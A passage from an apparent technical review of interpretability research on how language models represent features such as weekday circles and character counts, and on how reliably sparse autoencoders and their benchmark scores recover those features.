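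At layer 8 of Mistral, where both were fitted, the plane from the SAE worked nearly as well as the probe, scoring −2.01 against the probe's −2.58. The score is the original answer's logit (its value before conversion to a probability) minus the new answer's, so a negative score means that the new answer has overtaken the original. Two layers earlier, the same SAE plane still scored −2.32, while the probe scored 0.03. An auditor can thus use a group of factors to find a plane that the model uses, even if no single factor describes that plane.

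These interventions are good evidence that the model's calculation uses the day encoded in the plane. They do not show that the model adds days by rotating around the circle, since any encoding that keeps the seven days apart could pass the same test. They also do not show whether the positions between days represent anything. Engels and colleagues noted that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. But when they wrote "very early on Monday", the activation in Mistral shifted towards Sunday, and when they wrote "very late on Monday", it shifted towards Tuesday, which suggests that the model represents time on a continuous scale.

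Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested that suggestion, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day over many prompts and drew a smooth closed curve σ(*u*) through the seven averages. To steer a prompt about a day with average *c*, they replaced its activation *a* with

$$a'=a+\sigma(u)-c ,$$

and moved *u* around the curve in equal steps. If the curve were a continuous scale, equal steps should have roughly equal effects. With steering at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, so the response looked like a staircase with seven steps. The next layers' sensitivity to small changes also had seven minima, one at each day, and these extended outwards from the circle like spokes. Along the curve, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at them. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3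 in GPT-2 XL.

The response depends on which layer is steered. It was smoother at layer 28, close to the output, which may explain why an earlier experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues found gradual changes. Moving the activation near the output changes the scores of the day names fairly directly. When the intervention is at an early layer, the later layers can still process the intermediate points as they normally would.

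Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that might fill the gaps:

- **Clock time.** They wrote sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" for 22 hours and all seven days. The time shifted the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.
- **Effect of clock time.** They prompted the model with "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push along a separate late-early direction, outside the circle, changed it by between one and two hours.
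- **Uncertainty.** In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", growing uncertainty moved the activation inwards along one day's spoke. It did not move it round towards the other day.
- **Ordinary text.** In nearly 33,000 web excerpts that ended in a weekday, activations for the same day were widely scattered. To remove the effect of context, Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days into the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations. Seven clusters remained.

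The clock-time result is the clearest of these because it distinguishes a visible shift from one that affects the output. Engels and colleagues saw real shifts for early morning and late night, but in Llama almost all the information about the hour that affects the prediction lies outside the weekday plane. The sensitivity measurements are less decisive because the scores of the weekday names contribute a good deal to the pattern, and because researchers do not yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies the activations that a model normally produces.

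Together, the two papers support the view that the weekdays are represented as seven discrete states in a two-dimensional plane. Seven factors with one active at a time would identify these states correctly, but would not show that Monday lies next to Tuesday or that all seven share a plane. The finding may not extend to other circles, because weekdays are discrete, unlike colours and temperatures.

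### Circles without a circular variable

A circle can also appear when a model has only one-dimensional features, if those features are correlated. Gupta and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which correlations in the training data produced cyclical arrangements.

Suppose a model gives each weekday its own direction of length one, and gives similar directions to days that occur in similar texts. Let the cosine be 0.5 for days one apart, 0.2 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. Because these values repeat around the week, PCA without centring must return waves as its components. The first is constant across the days, with an eigenvalue of 2.60. The next two, each with an eigenvalue of 1.35, are

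$$\cos\frac{2\pi j}{7}\quad\text{and}\quad\sin\frac{2\pi j}{7},\qquad j=0,\dots,6 .$$

Plotting the days on these two components gives a regular heptagon in calendar order, although nothing in the construction represents an angle. The plot resembles the one from GPT-2, where the circle usually appeared in the second and third components and the first component measured intensity.

An auditor should therefore treat a circle in a PCA plot as a reason to run further tests. Even a causal test of the plane is not enough to show that the model computes with the circle. Gupta and colleagues also cite Feucht and colleagues, who found that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle to compute.

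### Counting characters on a curve

The positions between factors do seem to matter for a different variable, the number of characters since the last line break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to add up their lengths, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

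A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an *R*² of 0.985, which satisfies the definition of a linearly accessible feature (L2). Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages trace a twisting curve, with 95 per cent of their variance in six dimensions. An auditor who concluded from the probe that the count lies along a line would therefore be wrong. Both results can hold at once, as they do for the helix (cos *t*, sin *t*, *t*), where the third coordinate gives *t* exactly but the curve spans three dimensions.

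The dictionary had ten million features, ten of which tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, with wider ranges at higher counts. For most counts, two of the ten were active, and their relative strengths gave the position between them. The reconstruction from these ten features followed the true curve closely, roughly as a series of straight segments with slight kinks near the features.

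Gurnee and colleagues tested the six-dimensional subspace with two interventions. Removing it from an early layer had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the second intervention, they took a prompt with 42 characters on its last line and, in those six dimensions only, replaced the activation with the average for other character counts. This was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

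A curve makes sense as a compromise. Separate directions for all 150 counts would take up too much of the layer, while a single direction would leave neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. It also makes comparisons easy. According to Gurnee and colleagues, some attention heads (the parts of a language model that compare and move information between tokens) rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a chosen offset. In a simplified version on a circle, let *a* be the angle for the count, *b* the angle for the width and δ the offset. The inner product after the rotation is

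$$\cos(b-a-\delta),$$

which is largest when the remaining space equals δ. Several heads with different offsets can then estimate how many characters remain.

An auditor with only the list of factors would have to describe this comparison as a large table of interactions between count factors and width factors. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a "complexity tax". The table could be accurate, and the ten factors did lead them to the curve, but the rotation explains the table's pattern in one step.

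### How SAEs divide curved features

The character-count factors came from one unusually well understood task. Bhalla and colleagues studied SAEs more generally and distinguished three outcomes. An SAE captures a manifold if one small group of factors spans the space around it and reconstructs all of it. It shatters the manifold if different factors cover separate regions and are rarely active together. In dilution, which lies between the two, many redundant factors overlap irregularly.

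They proved that capture follows under fairly strict conditions. Suppose the manifold lies in *k* dimensions, some *k* factors span exactly those dimensions, and the reconstruction error is low. An ideal sparse decoder then captures the manifold if no two factors in the dictionary have an absolute cosine of

$$\frac{1}{2k-1}$$

or more. For a plane the limit is one third, and for six dimensions it is one eleventh. Seven evenly spaced factors on a circle are far outside the limit, since neighbours have a cosine of 0.62. The theorem also says little about what a trained encoder will do.

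Bhalla and colleagues made synthetic data by mixing 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on it. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, they broke the shapes up, and with many more, they diluted them.

Real SAEs also fell short of capture. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept those with an explained variance above 85 per cent. For each known manifold, they added latents one by one, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The number needed was well above the number of dimensions in the space around the manifold. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that followed the last digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

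The results confirm that the circle calculation describes a practical problem, although the SAEs neither used the smallest possible group nor cut the manifolds into neat arcs. An auditor who inspects such a dictionary one factor at a time may find a latent for years ending in 7 and miss the timeline it belongs to.

### Codes that depend on size

A model can also store different things at different distances along the same direction. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found this in gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single vector as their memory. The task was to repeat a sequence of up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols.

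Take two token directions *a* and *b*, and give the first three positions the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The memory of two sequences is then

$$\text{“a b a”}:\ 1.01\,a+0.1\,b,\qquad\text{“a a b”}:\ 1.1\,a+0.01\,b .$$

A linear decomposition with the factors *a* and *b* fits both sequences exactly. An auditor who reads the coefficients as strengths would report that both sequences contain a lot of *a* and a little *b*. The decimal places of the coefficients encode the order of the tokens. To recover the order, the network outputs the token with the largest contribution, subtracts that contribution, and repeats with what remains. Csordás and colleagues call this encoding an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

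The experiment tested three hypotheses by intervening on the final memory vector. Under the first, each position has its own linear subspace, and under the second, each pair of neighbouring tokens has one. To test the third, the onion hypothesis, the intervention replaced a token by adding the difference between two learned token directions, scaled according to the position. The table gives the percentage of interventions that produced the intended sequence.

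| Units in the network | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The smallest networks solved the task with at least 95 per cent accuracy, so they contained the information that the linear interventions failed to find. When Csordás and colleagues removed the exponential part of the scaling, the accuracy of the onion intervention at 64 units fell from 87 to 21 per cent. An ordinary nonlinear probe also failed to read the whole sequence at once from these networks, but a probe that removed one token after another succeeded.

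The largest networks have a separate subspace for each position, yet the onion intervention still succeeds on them 94 per cent of the time. Csordás and colleagues think its flexible scaling can imitate the linear code. A successful intervention therefore does not rule out a different account of the same network, and the small networks are informative mainly because the linear accounts fail on them.

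This is a narrow counterexample to the claim that networks store everything as linear features. It comes from small GRUs trained on an artificial task, and the code only suits sequences that the network reads back in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suspect that large language models could have a reason to use similar codes, because these models have to fit very many features into a limited space.

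If a coefficient measures strength, changing it gradually should make an effect stronger or weaker. But in the onion code, lowering the coefficient of *b* from 0.1 to 0.01 moves *b* from the second position towards the third. An auditor can check for this kind of behavior by sweeping a coefficient over its natural range and looking for changes in the kind of effect as well as its size. An auditor who tests only one or two steering strengths could easily miss these changes.

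### Why nonlinear factors are not an easy remedy

An auditor could respond to these cases by replacing the linear decomposition with a nonlinear one, such as an autoencoder whose decoder is a deep network. Such a decoder can represent a curve with a single coordinate, but it can also represent the same curve with many other coordinate systems.

Without constraints, a linear factorisation's dictionary can be changed by any invertible matrix, while a nonlinear factorisation can be changed by almost any invertible function. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent variables cannot in general be recovered from nonlinear mixtures, although linear mixtures of independent non-Gaussian variables can be separated. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result for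 methods that try to give each underlying variable its own coordinate. For any set of two or more independent continuous variables, infinitely many other sets have the same distribution but mix all the original variables together.

Two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance provide an example. Their points form a round cloud. Rotating each point around the centre by 90 degrees times its distance from the centre moves (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (2, 0) to (−2, 0). The cloud looks the same afterwards, because it is round and each point stays at the same distance from the centre. The new coordinates are also independent Gaussian variables, but changing only the first original variable changes both of them. A flexible decoder can undo the rotation before it reconstructs the activations, so neither the fit nor the independence of the coordinates can distinguish the original pair from the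 new one.

Locatello and colleagues also tested the problem in practice by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets whose underlying variables they knew. Random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Success is still possible under their theorem when the data have a special structure, but the method has to assume the right structure, and the fit alone cannot confirm that assumption.

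Extra information can remove much of the ambiguity. Suppose the inputs come from two collections, and only the first variable's spread differs, being larger in the second collection. The second cloud is then an oval, so the twist changes its shape, and the twisted coordinates are no longer independent there. An auditor who requires independence within both collections can reject them. Later results in nonlinear independent component analysis generalise this. With enough suitable variation between known conditions, the variables can be recovered apart from their order and a separate rescaling of each one.

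That rescaling can itself be nonlinear. A recovered temperature coordinate might order values correctly from cold to hot, but equal steps along it might not be equal steps in temperature. The conditions can be time, labels or known relations between inputs, such as pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. The proofs also require the variables to be independent within each condition, which is hard to defend for concepts in ordinary text.

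*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that causal tests, which use the later layers as well as the activations, do not help if the auditor may use any nonlinear map. The paper studied causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The auditor translates a hidden state into the algorithm's variables with an invertible map, replaces one variable with its value from another input, translates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. The intervention succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same replacement.

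Sutter and colleagues proved, under fairly weak assumptions, that for any network and any algorithm, some map matches the two perfectly. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. An activation then identifies its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can look up the value that the algorithm would have computed. Another is that the later layers can produce every possible output from some activation, so the map can translate an altered value into an activation that gives the required answer. In such a match, the map performs the computation that the auditor attributes to the network.

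The effect also appeared in trained maps. The test task was indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". With nonlinear maps, untrained, randomly initialised language models reached 100 per cent on the intervention test. The smallest trained models in the Pythia family also matched the algorithm, although they could not do the task.

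The theorem shows that an audit can't treat success with an unrestricted map as evidence of a nonlinear code, but it isn't evidence that networks lack such codes. Limiting the map to linear functions avoids this problem but excludes some codes in advance, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. The complexity of the map is still somewhat informative, since Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed.

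The onion experiments suggest how an auditor can use a nonlinear hypothesis responsibly. Csordás and colleagues specified a code with one direction per token and a short formula for the scale at each position. Their intervention lost most of its accuracy without the exponential scaling, and it worked less well on small networks with linear codes. A hypothesis this specific can be refuted, which is hardly possible for a map that can take any form. But the intervention also worked on large networks with a different code, so the auditor should report how rival hypotheses performed on the same network.

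### Factors with several dimensions

Between single directions and unrestricted functions there is an intermediate option. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of low-dimensional features, each in its own subspace:

$$a(x)\approx V_1f_1(x)+V_2f_2(x)+\dots$$

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is a low-dimensional vector, such as a point on the weekday circle, and the columns of *V*ᵢ span its subspace. The subspaces add linearly and should be nearly perpendicular. Within a subspace, the points can form any shape, such as a line, a circle or seven clusters. If every subspace has one dimension, the formula reduces to the usual linear hypothesis.

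This choice also removes some disagreements between refits. In the clock example, every rotated set of three factors spans the same plane, so the auditor can report the plane and use separate tests to determine what its points mean.

Current methods build these subspaces by grouping ordinary SAE factors, and the grouping rule matters. Engels and colleagues grouped factors that point in similar directions, which was enough to find the weekday circle. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail because factors that span the same subspace, or that cover distant parts of one curve, may be perpendicular. They recommend grouping factors by when they are active.

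Simply counting how often two latents are active together would favour latents that are active on almost everything. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if latent *i* is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i b_is_i\Big).$$

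The terms *b*ᵢ account for how often each latent is active overall, and *J*ᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents. Latents that jointly span a subspace tend to have positive links. Latents that cover different arcs of one circle have negative links, because when one is active the others usually are not. Strong links of either sign can therefore identify a group.

On three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature), this measure and a simpler one based on conditional co-activation separated the groups most clearly, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. The comparison used only the top three latents for each manifold. When applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered the groups for colours and temperature and also found an unfamiliar one that seemed to track measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call grouping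 a workaround, because latents that respond to several manifolds make the links less clear and the SAE's training objective never rewards a coherent group.

Once an auditor has a candidate group, the weekday experiments suggest a sequence of tests:

1. Reconstruct the activations from the group alone and look at their shape. Check that the subspace recurs when the dictionary is refitted.
2. Replace the relevant word or value in the same context, subtract the average over the variants, and see whether ordinary inputs fill the spaces between known values.
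3. Steer through the subspace in equal steps at an early layer, and compare the effects with those of random directions of the same length.
4. Name in advance what an intermediate point should mean, then test that particular prediction, as Gupta and colleagues did with the hour of departure.

A group that passes only the first test supports a claim about a subspace. The second and third tests help show whether the subspace holds separate states or a continuous range, and the fourth tests a proposed meaning. The procedure is easiest for variables such as dates or character counts, whose values an auditor can list in advance. Nobody has a comparable list for a concept such as deception, and the auditor may not be able to say what a point halfway along the curve should mean.

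## Trying the method where the answer is known, and against random controls

An auditor who can't say in advance what a concept's values should look like can still test the method on data with known features. The researcher chooses the features, builds data from them, runs the decomposition and counts how many of the features it recovers. Hoyer's images of bars were a small test of this kind. Another check compares the decomposition's scores with those of one that has learned little or nothing. If the scores are about the same, they are no evidence that the real decomposition has found the model's features.

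### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions. Each feature had a random direction *f*ᵢ of length one, and each activation was the sum

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i ,$$

where *b*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is absent, and *c*ᵢ is its strength. About 20 features were present on average. In the simpler version all features were equally common. In the more realistic version the commonest appeared in about 6 per cent of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million.

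Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, which matched the data, but an auditor of a real network would know neither number. Besides TopK and JumpReLU, Korznikov and colleagues tested BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each input. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first few latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own.

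With equal frequencies, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The other three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a factor with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. With varying frequencies, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others between 7 and 9 per cent.

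Wrong factors can fit this well because an SAE selects from so many. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with a typical activation, so that direction alone accounts for about 12 per cent of the activation's squared length. The SAE can then add about 19 more directions to improve the fit.

The frequencies explain much of the second result. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the commonest features. Under the distribution in this test, the commonest share *q* of the features accounts for a fraction

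$$\frac{1-10^{-4.3q}}{1-10^{-4.3}}$$

of all feature occurrences. The commonest 8 per cent account for 55 per cent of occurrences, and the commonest 43 per cent for almost 99 per cent. An SAE that finds only the commonest 43 per cent therefore misses more than half of the features, yet those features have almost no influence on the reconstruction error. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour can't rely on explained variance to show that the dictionary covers it.

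With the unknown constants set to one, the formulas of Garg and colleagues imply that sparse optimisation needs about 100 dimensions for the number of features in this test, and a linear readout needs about 680. A one-pass encoder therefore had little chance of reading every coefficient correctly in 100 dimensions. But TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the directions were recoverable, so crowding alone does not explain the other designs' poorer results. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions.

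Their planted features were also independent of one another, whereas real features form hierarchies and tend to occur together. They argue that a more realistic test would only be harder.

### Planting features with hierarchy and correlation

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides such a test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, each with three levels below the root. A feature below the root can be present only if its parent is, and features with the same parent exclude one another, as "dog" and "bird" do for a single animal. Weaker correlations link features across the whole set. On average, 34 features are present at once. The directions overlap about as much as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect a billion features to overlap in a layer the size of Gemma-2-2B's.

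They deliberately trained SAEs with fewer latents (4,096) than there were features, because they believe SAEs for language models are always too small as well. They treated each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it and computed its F1 score. This score combines precision (the share of the latent's activations where the feature is present) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences where the latent is active). The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, peaked at about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained on labelled activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

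The gap is between two of Shi and colleagues' levels. The features are accessible (L2), because a linear readout can recover them almost perfectly when labels are available. But SAEs, which don't use labels, don't fully identify them (L3). Changing the sparsity did not close the gap. With more latents active, recall rose but precision fell.

The linear representation hypothesis holds exactly in these data, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the imperfect recovery to the SAEs and their training. The small dictionary may be part of the cause, since 4,096 latents can reduce the error by mixing several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and regard recovery with too few latents as the problem to solve. But three of the four designs tested by Korznikov and colleagues failed even with a dictionary of the right size, so a lack of latents can't be the whole explanation.

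Solving for the coefficients of each input helps if the dictionary is right, as FISTA did with the true dictionary in the experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, but training with a more flexible encoder can make the dictionary worse. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the factor with the largest projection on the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with the residual. It had the best explained variance of the five designs but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the other SAEs explained less variance, as expected, but the Matching Pursuit SAE explained more and its recovery got worse. Packing the features makes them overlap more, which gives a flexible encoder more wrong combinations that happen to fit.

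The ranking of the designs is less certain than these results suggest. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on this benchmark, using the settings from their own test, and scored recovery by the average cosine between each feature and the nearest factor. With 20 latents active, TopK scored 0.644 and Matryoshka 0.309, the lowest of the four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, used a different matching rule, and gave their Matryoshka SAEs a modified loss that revives inactive latents. An auditor should run a planted test with the exact code and settings of the audit instead of relying on a design's published rank.

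Passing the benchmark would still be limited evidence that a method works on a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, meaning that a method that fails it is unlikely to work on a real network. They don't know how many features a language model has, how strongly these correlate, or what other structure the benchmark lacks. It also has no curved features, such as the character count.

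### Networks that play board games

Models trained on board games are a middle ground between artificial activations and ordinary language models. The network learns its own representation, but researchers know the state of the game at every move. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the approach with a small GPT model trained to predict Othello moves from lists of moves alone, with no information about the rules or the board. A nonlinear probe could still read the positions of the discs from the model's activations.

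In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) evaluated SAEs on this kind of model and on a chess model of the same architecture trained on 16 million human games. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time, and a linear probe can read the board from its activations. The properties to look for, such as a knight on f3, are therefore easy to list.

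Coverage is the F1 score of the latent that best detects each property, averaged over all properties. In chess, the best SAE reached a coverage of 0.48. Linear probes reached 0.98, so almost all the information was available in a linear form. An SAE fitted to an untrained network of the same kind reached only 0.11.

The comparison with the untrained network is the most useful part for an audit, because it shows that most of the SAE's score depends on what the chess model learned rather than on the text of the games or on having thousands of latents to choose from. The gap between 0.48 and 0.98 is harder to interpret. The SAE may have missed some of the model's features, but the model may also combine squares and pieces in ways that don't match the list. A latent that activates for a knight on either of two squares would get a low score for both properties, even if the model treats those squares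 alike.

### SAEs with random parts

For ordinary language models no such list exists, and researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues asked how high these scores get when an SAE can learn only some of its parts. They compared fully trained SAEs with three controls:

- **Random factors.** The factors stay at their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- **Random encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent. The thresholds and the factors still learn.
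- **Nearly random factors.** The factors can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK, with about 160 latents active per token.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
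|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Random factors | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Nearly random factors | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

Probing here means choosing the latents that differ most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and training a classifier on them. Random guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether an intervention can change one fact about a subject without changing the others. For example, the researchers train a mask to select which latents to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model's answer for the country Paris is in changes to Japan, but its answer for the language spoken there remains French.

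Korznikov and colleagues also measured interpretability. One language model described each of 200 latents from the examples that activated it most strongly, and a second used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the latent. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.87 for the best control. Some of the control's latents responded to abstract ideas, such as kindness and other positive traits.

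In the paper's summary, the trained SAE scores 0.90 on interpretability against 0.87 for the controls, 0.72 against 0.69 on probing, and 0.72 against 0.73 on causal editing. These comparisons use the best of the three controls for each measure, and no single control did as well as the trained SAE on all three measures. The 0.69 for probing came from the SAE with random factors, which scored only 0.55 on causal editing. The SAE with nearly random factors matched the trained SAE on causal editing but was well behind in probing with five latents.

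Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the controls in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 comparisons and at causal editing in 20. With only three seeds, a non-significant difference does not show that two SAEs perform equally well.

The controls also learn a good deal. Even the strictest one trains a full encoder, and its random factors have the same covariance as real activations. The nearly random factors have more freedom than the name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 with the random start *r* allows a factor of the form

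$$w=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,$$

where *u* is any direction perpendicular to *r*. If *u* is a feature's direction, the factor has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any factor being able to reach a given feature's direction is practically zero. This is right for an exact match, and even for a cosine of 0.8 or more with a feature perpendicular to every start. It does not rule out factors that have learned to point partly towards features.

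They also tried stricter limits. At a cosine of 0.95, where the learned part can have a length of at most 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.691, but the one-latent probing score was still 0.637 and the causal editing score 0.681. So the scores researchers use to argue that features are meaningful changed less than the reconstruction did.

Causal editing scores need their own baseline, because an SAE that has captured nothing can score nearly as high as a trained one. In one failed run on a layer of Llama, a control SAE with random factors explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

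Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores rather than of SAEs, and the evidence supports this reading. A high interpretability or probing score doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's features, because factors close to random can get almost the same score. Trained factors may still be better than random ones, and a circuit-level test discussed in the next section does separate the two. The controls also help explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different factors. In one run, explained variance had already reached 0.80, out of a final 0.86, while most factors were still close to their random starting values.

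### SAEs on untrained networks

Freezing part of an SAE tests what the dictionary has learned. To test whether the dictionary reflects anything the network has learned, researchers can replace the network with an untrained one. Heap and colleagues found, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), that SAEs produce features even from language models with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues list a result of this kind among the known limitations of SAEs.

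This is less strange than it sounds. A language model begins by giving each token a vector. If these vectors are random, "Paris" still has the same vector every time, and an SAE can learn a latent that responds to "Paris" and nothing else. A language model would describe that latent perfectly. Random layers can also preserve structure that was in the input. If an input is a sparse sum of patterns and a layer applies a random linear map *R*, then

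$$R(c_1f_1+c_2f_2+\dots)=c_1(Rf_1)+c_2(Rf_2)+\dots$$

The directions change but the coefficients don't, so the output is exactly as sparse as the input. Untrained nonlinear layers distort this sparse structure but don't necessarily destroy it.

An auditor can run this control by fitting the same kind of SAE to an untrained copy of the model, with the same texts and settings. If a latent for "Paris" appears in both, the trained model may well represent "Paris", but the latent is no evidence that training produced that representation. The chess result shows that the outcome depends on which feature is tested. Many latents of an untrained network may have clear descriptions, but few of them track where the pieces stand, because that takes a computation over the whole game. The control is most informative when the claim concerns something that can't be read from the current word alone, such as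 whether a speaker is lying.

### Testing the scores themselves

The scores in these comparisons also have errors. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six scores from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE evaluations. One test used a public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and two damaged versions of it. In the shuffled version, each latent had another latent's factor. In the random version, all the weights were random, and a threshold kept the usual number of latents active.

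| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled factors | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, standard version | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, larger version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the factors ruins the reconstruction but leaves probing and interpretability scores unchanged, because those scores depend only on when each latent is active. They are therefore evidence about the encoder, and an auditor can't use them to support a claim that the model stores a feature along a particular direction.

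The random SAE did clearly worse on the first five scores, unlike the controls of Korznikov and colleagues. The difference is that none of its parameters were learned, apart from the single threshold that Chanin set. Even so, a probe using five random latents reached an accuracy of 0.74. An auditor who compared this with the 0.5 expected from guessing might mistake the random SAE for a weak but useful one.

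The last two scores in the table involve deleting latents. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. The evaluator deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, the evaluator deletes the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and measures how much more this harms that probe than the probes for other professions.

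Both scores separate the original SAE from the damaged ones in the table, though the difference for targeted probe perturbation is small and noisy. But both failed when Chanin applied them to planted features from the benchmark described above, so a score can pass a comparison with random SAEs and still rank trained ones wrongly. A perfect SAE, built from the 4,096 most common true directions and their exact coefficients, scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the evaluator deleted 500 latents instead of the usual ten, SAEs with better directions tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of about zero at its usual setting. On Gemma, both scores fell during training when the evaluator deleted 500 latents. Chanin recommends using neither score, and for spurious correlation removal, the result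 with the perfect SAE is enough to justify that.

Probing did better on planted features. With one latent and one feature to detect, its rank correlation with the quality of the directions was 0.70. But with 16 latents, accuracy was close to its ceiling, above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while the average cosine between an SAE's factors and the matching features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. So an SAE can detect a concept almost perfectly even when its factors point well away from the true directions. The test could not include interpretability or causal editing, because they need real text or a real language model.

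Chanin also repeated each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation *s*, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2*s*. Since *s* itself comes from only five runs, a difference is reliable at the 95 per cent level only if it exceeds

$$2.78\times\sqrt2\,s\approx3.93\,s .$$

For standard probing with one latent, *s* was 0.009, so two SAEs have to differ by more than 0.035 for the difference to count as reliable from one run each. The gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the best control in the experiment above would be too small. The larger version of the probing test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, needs a difference of only 0.004.

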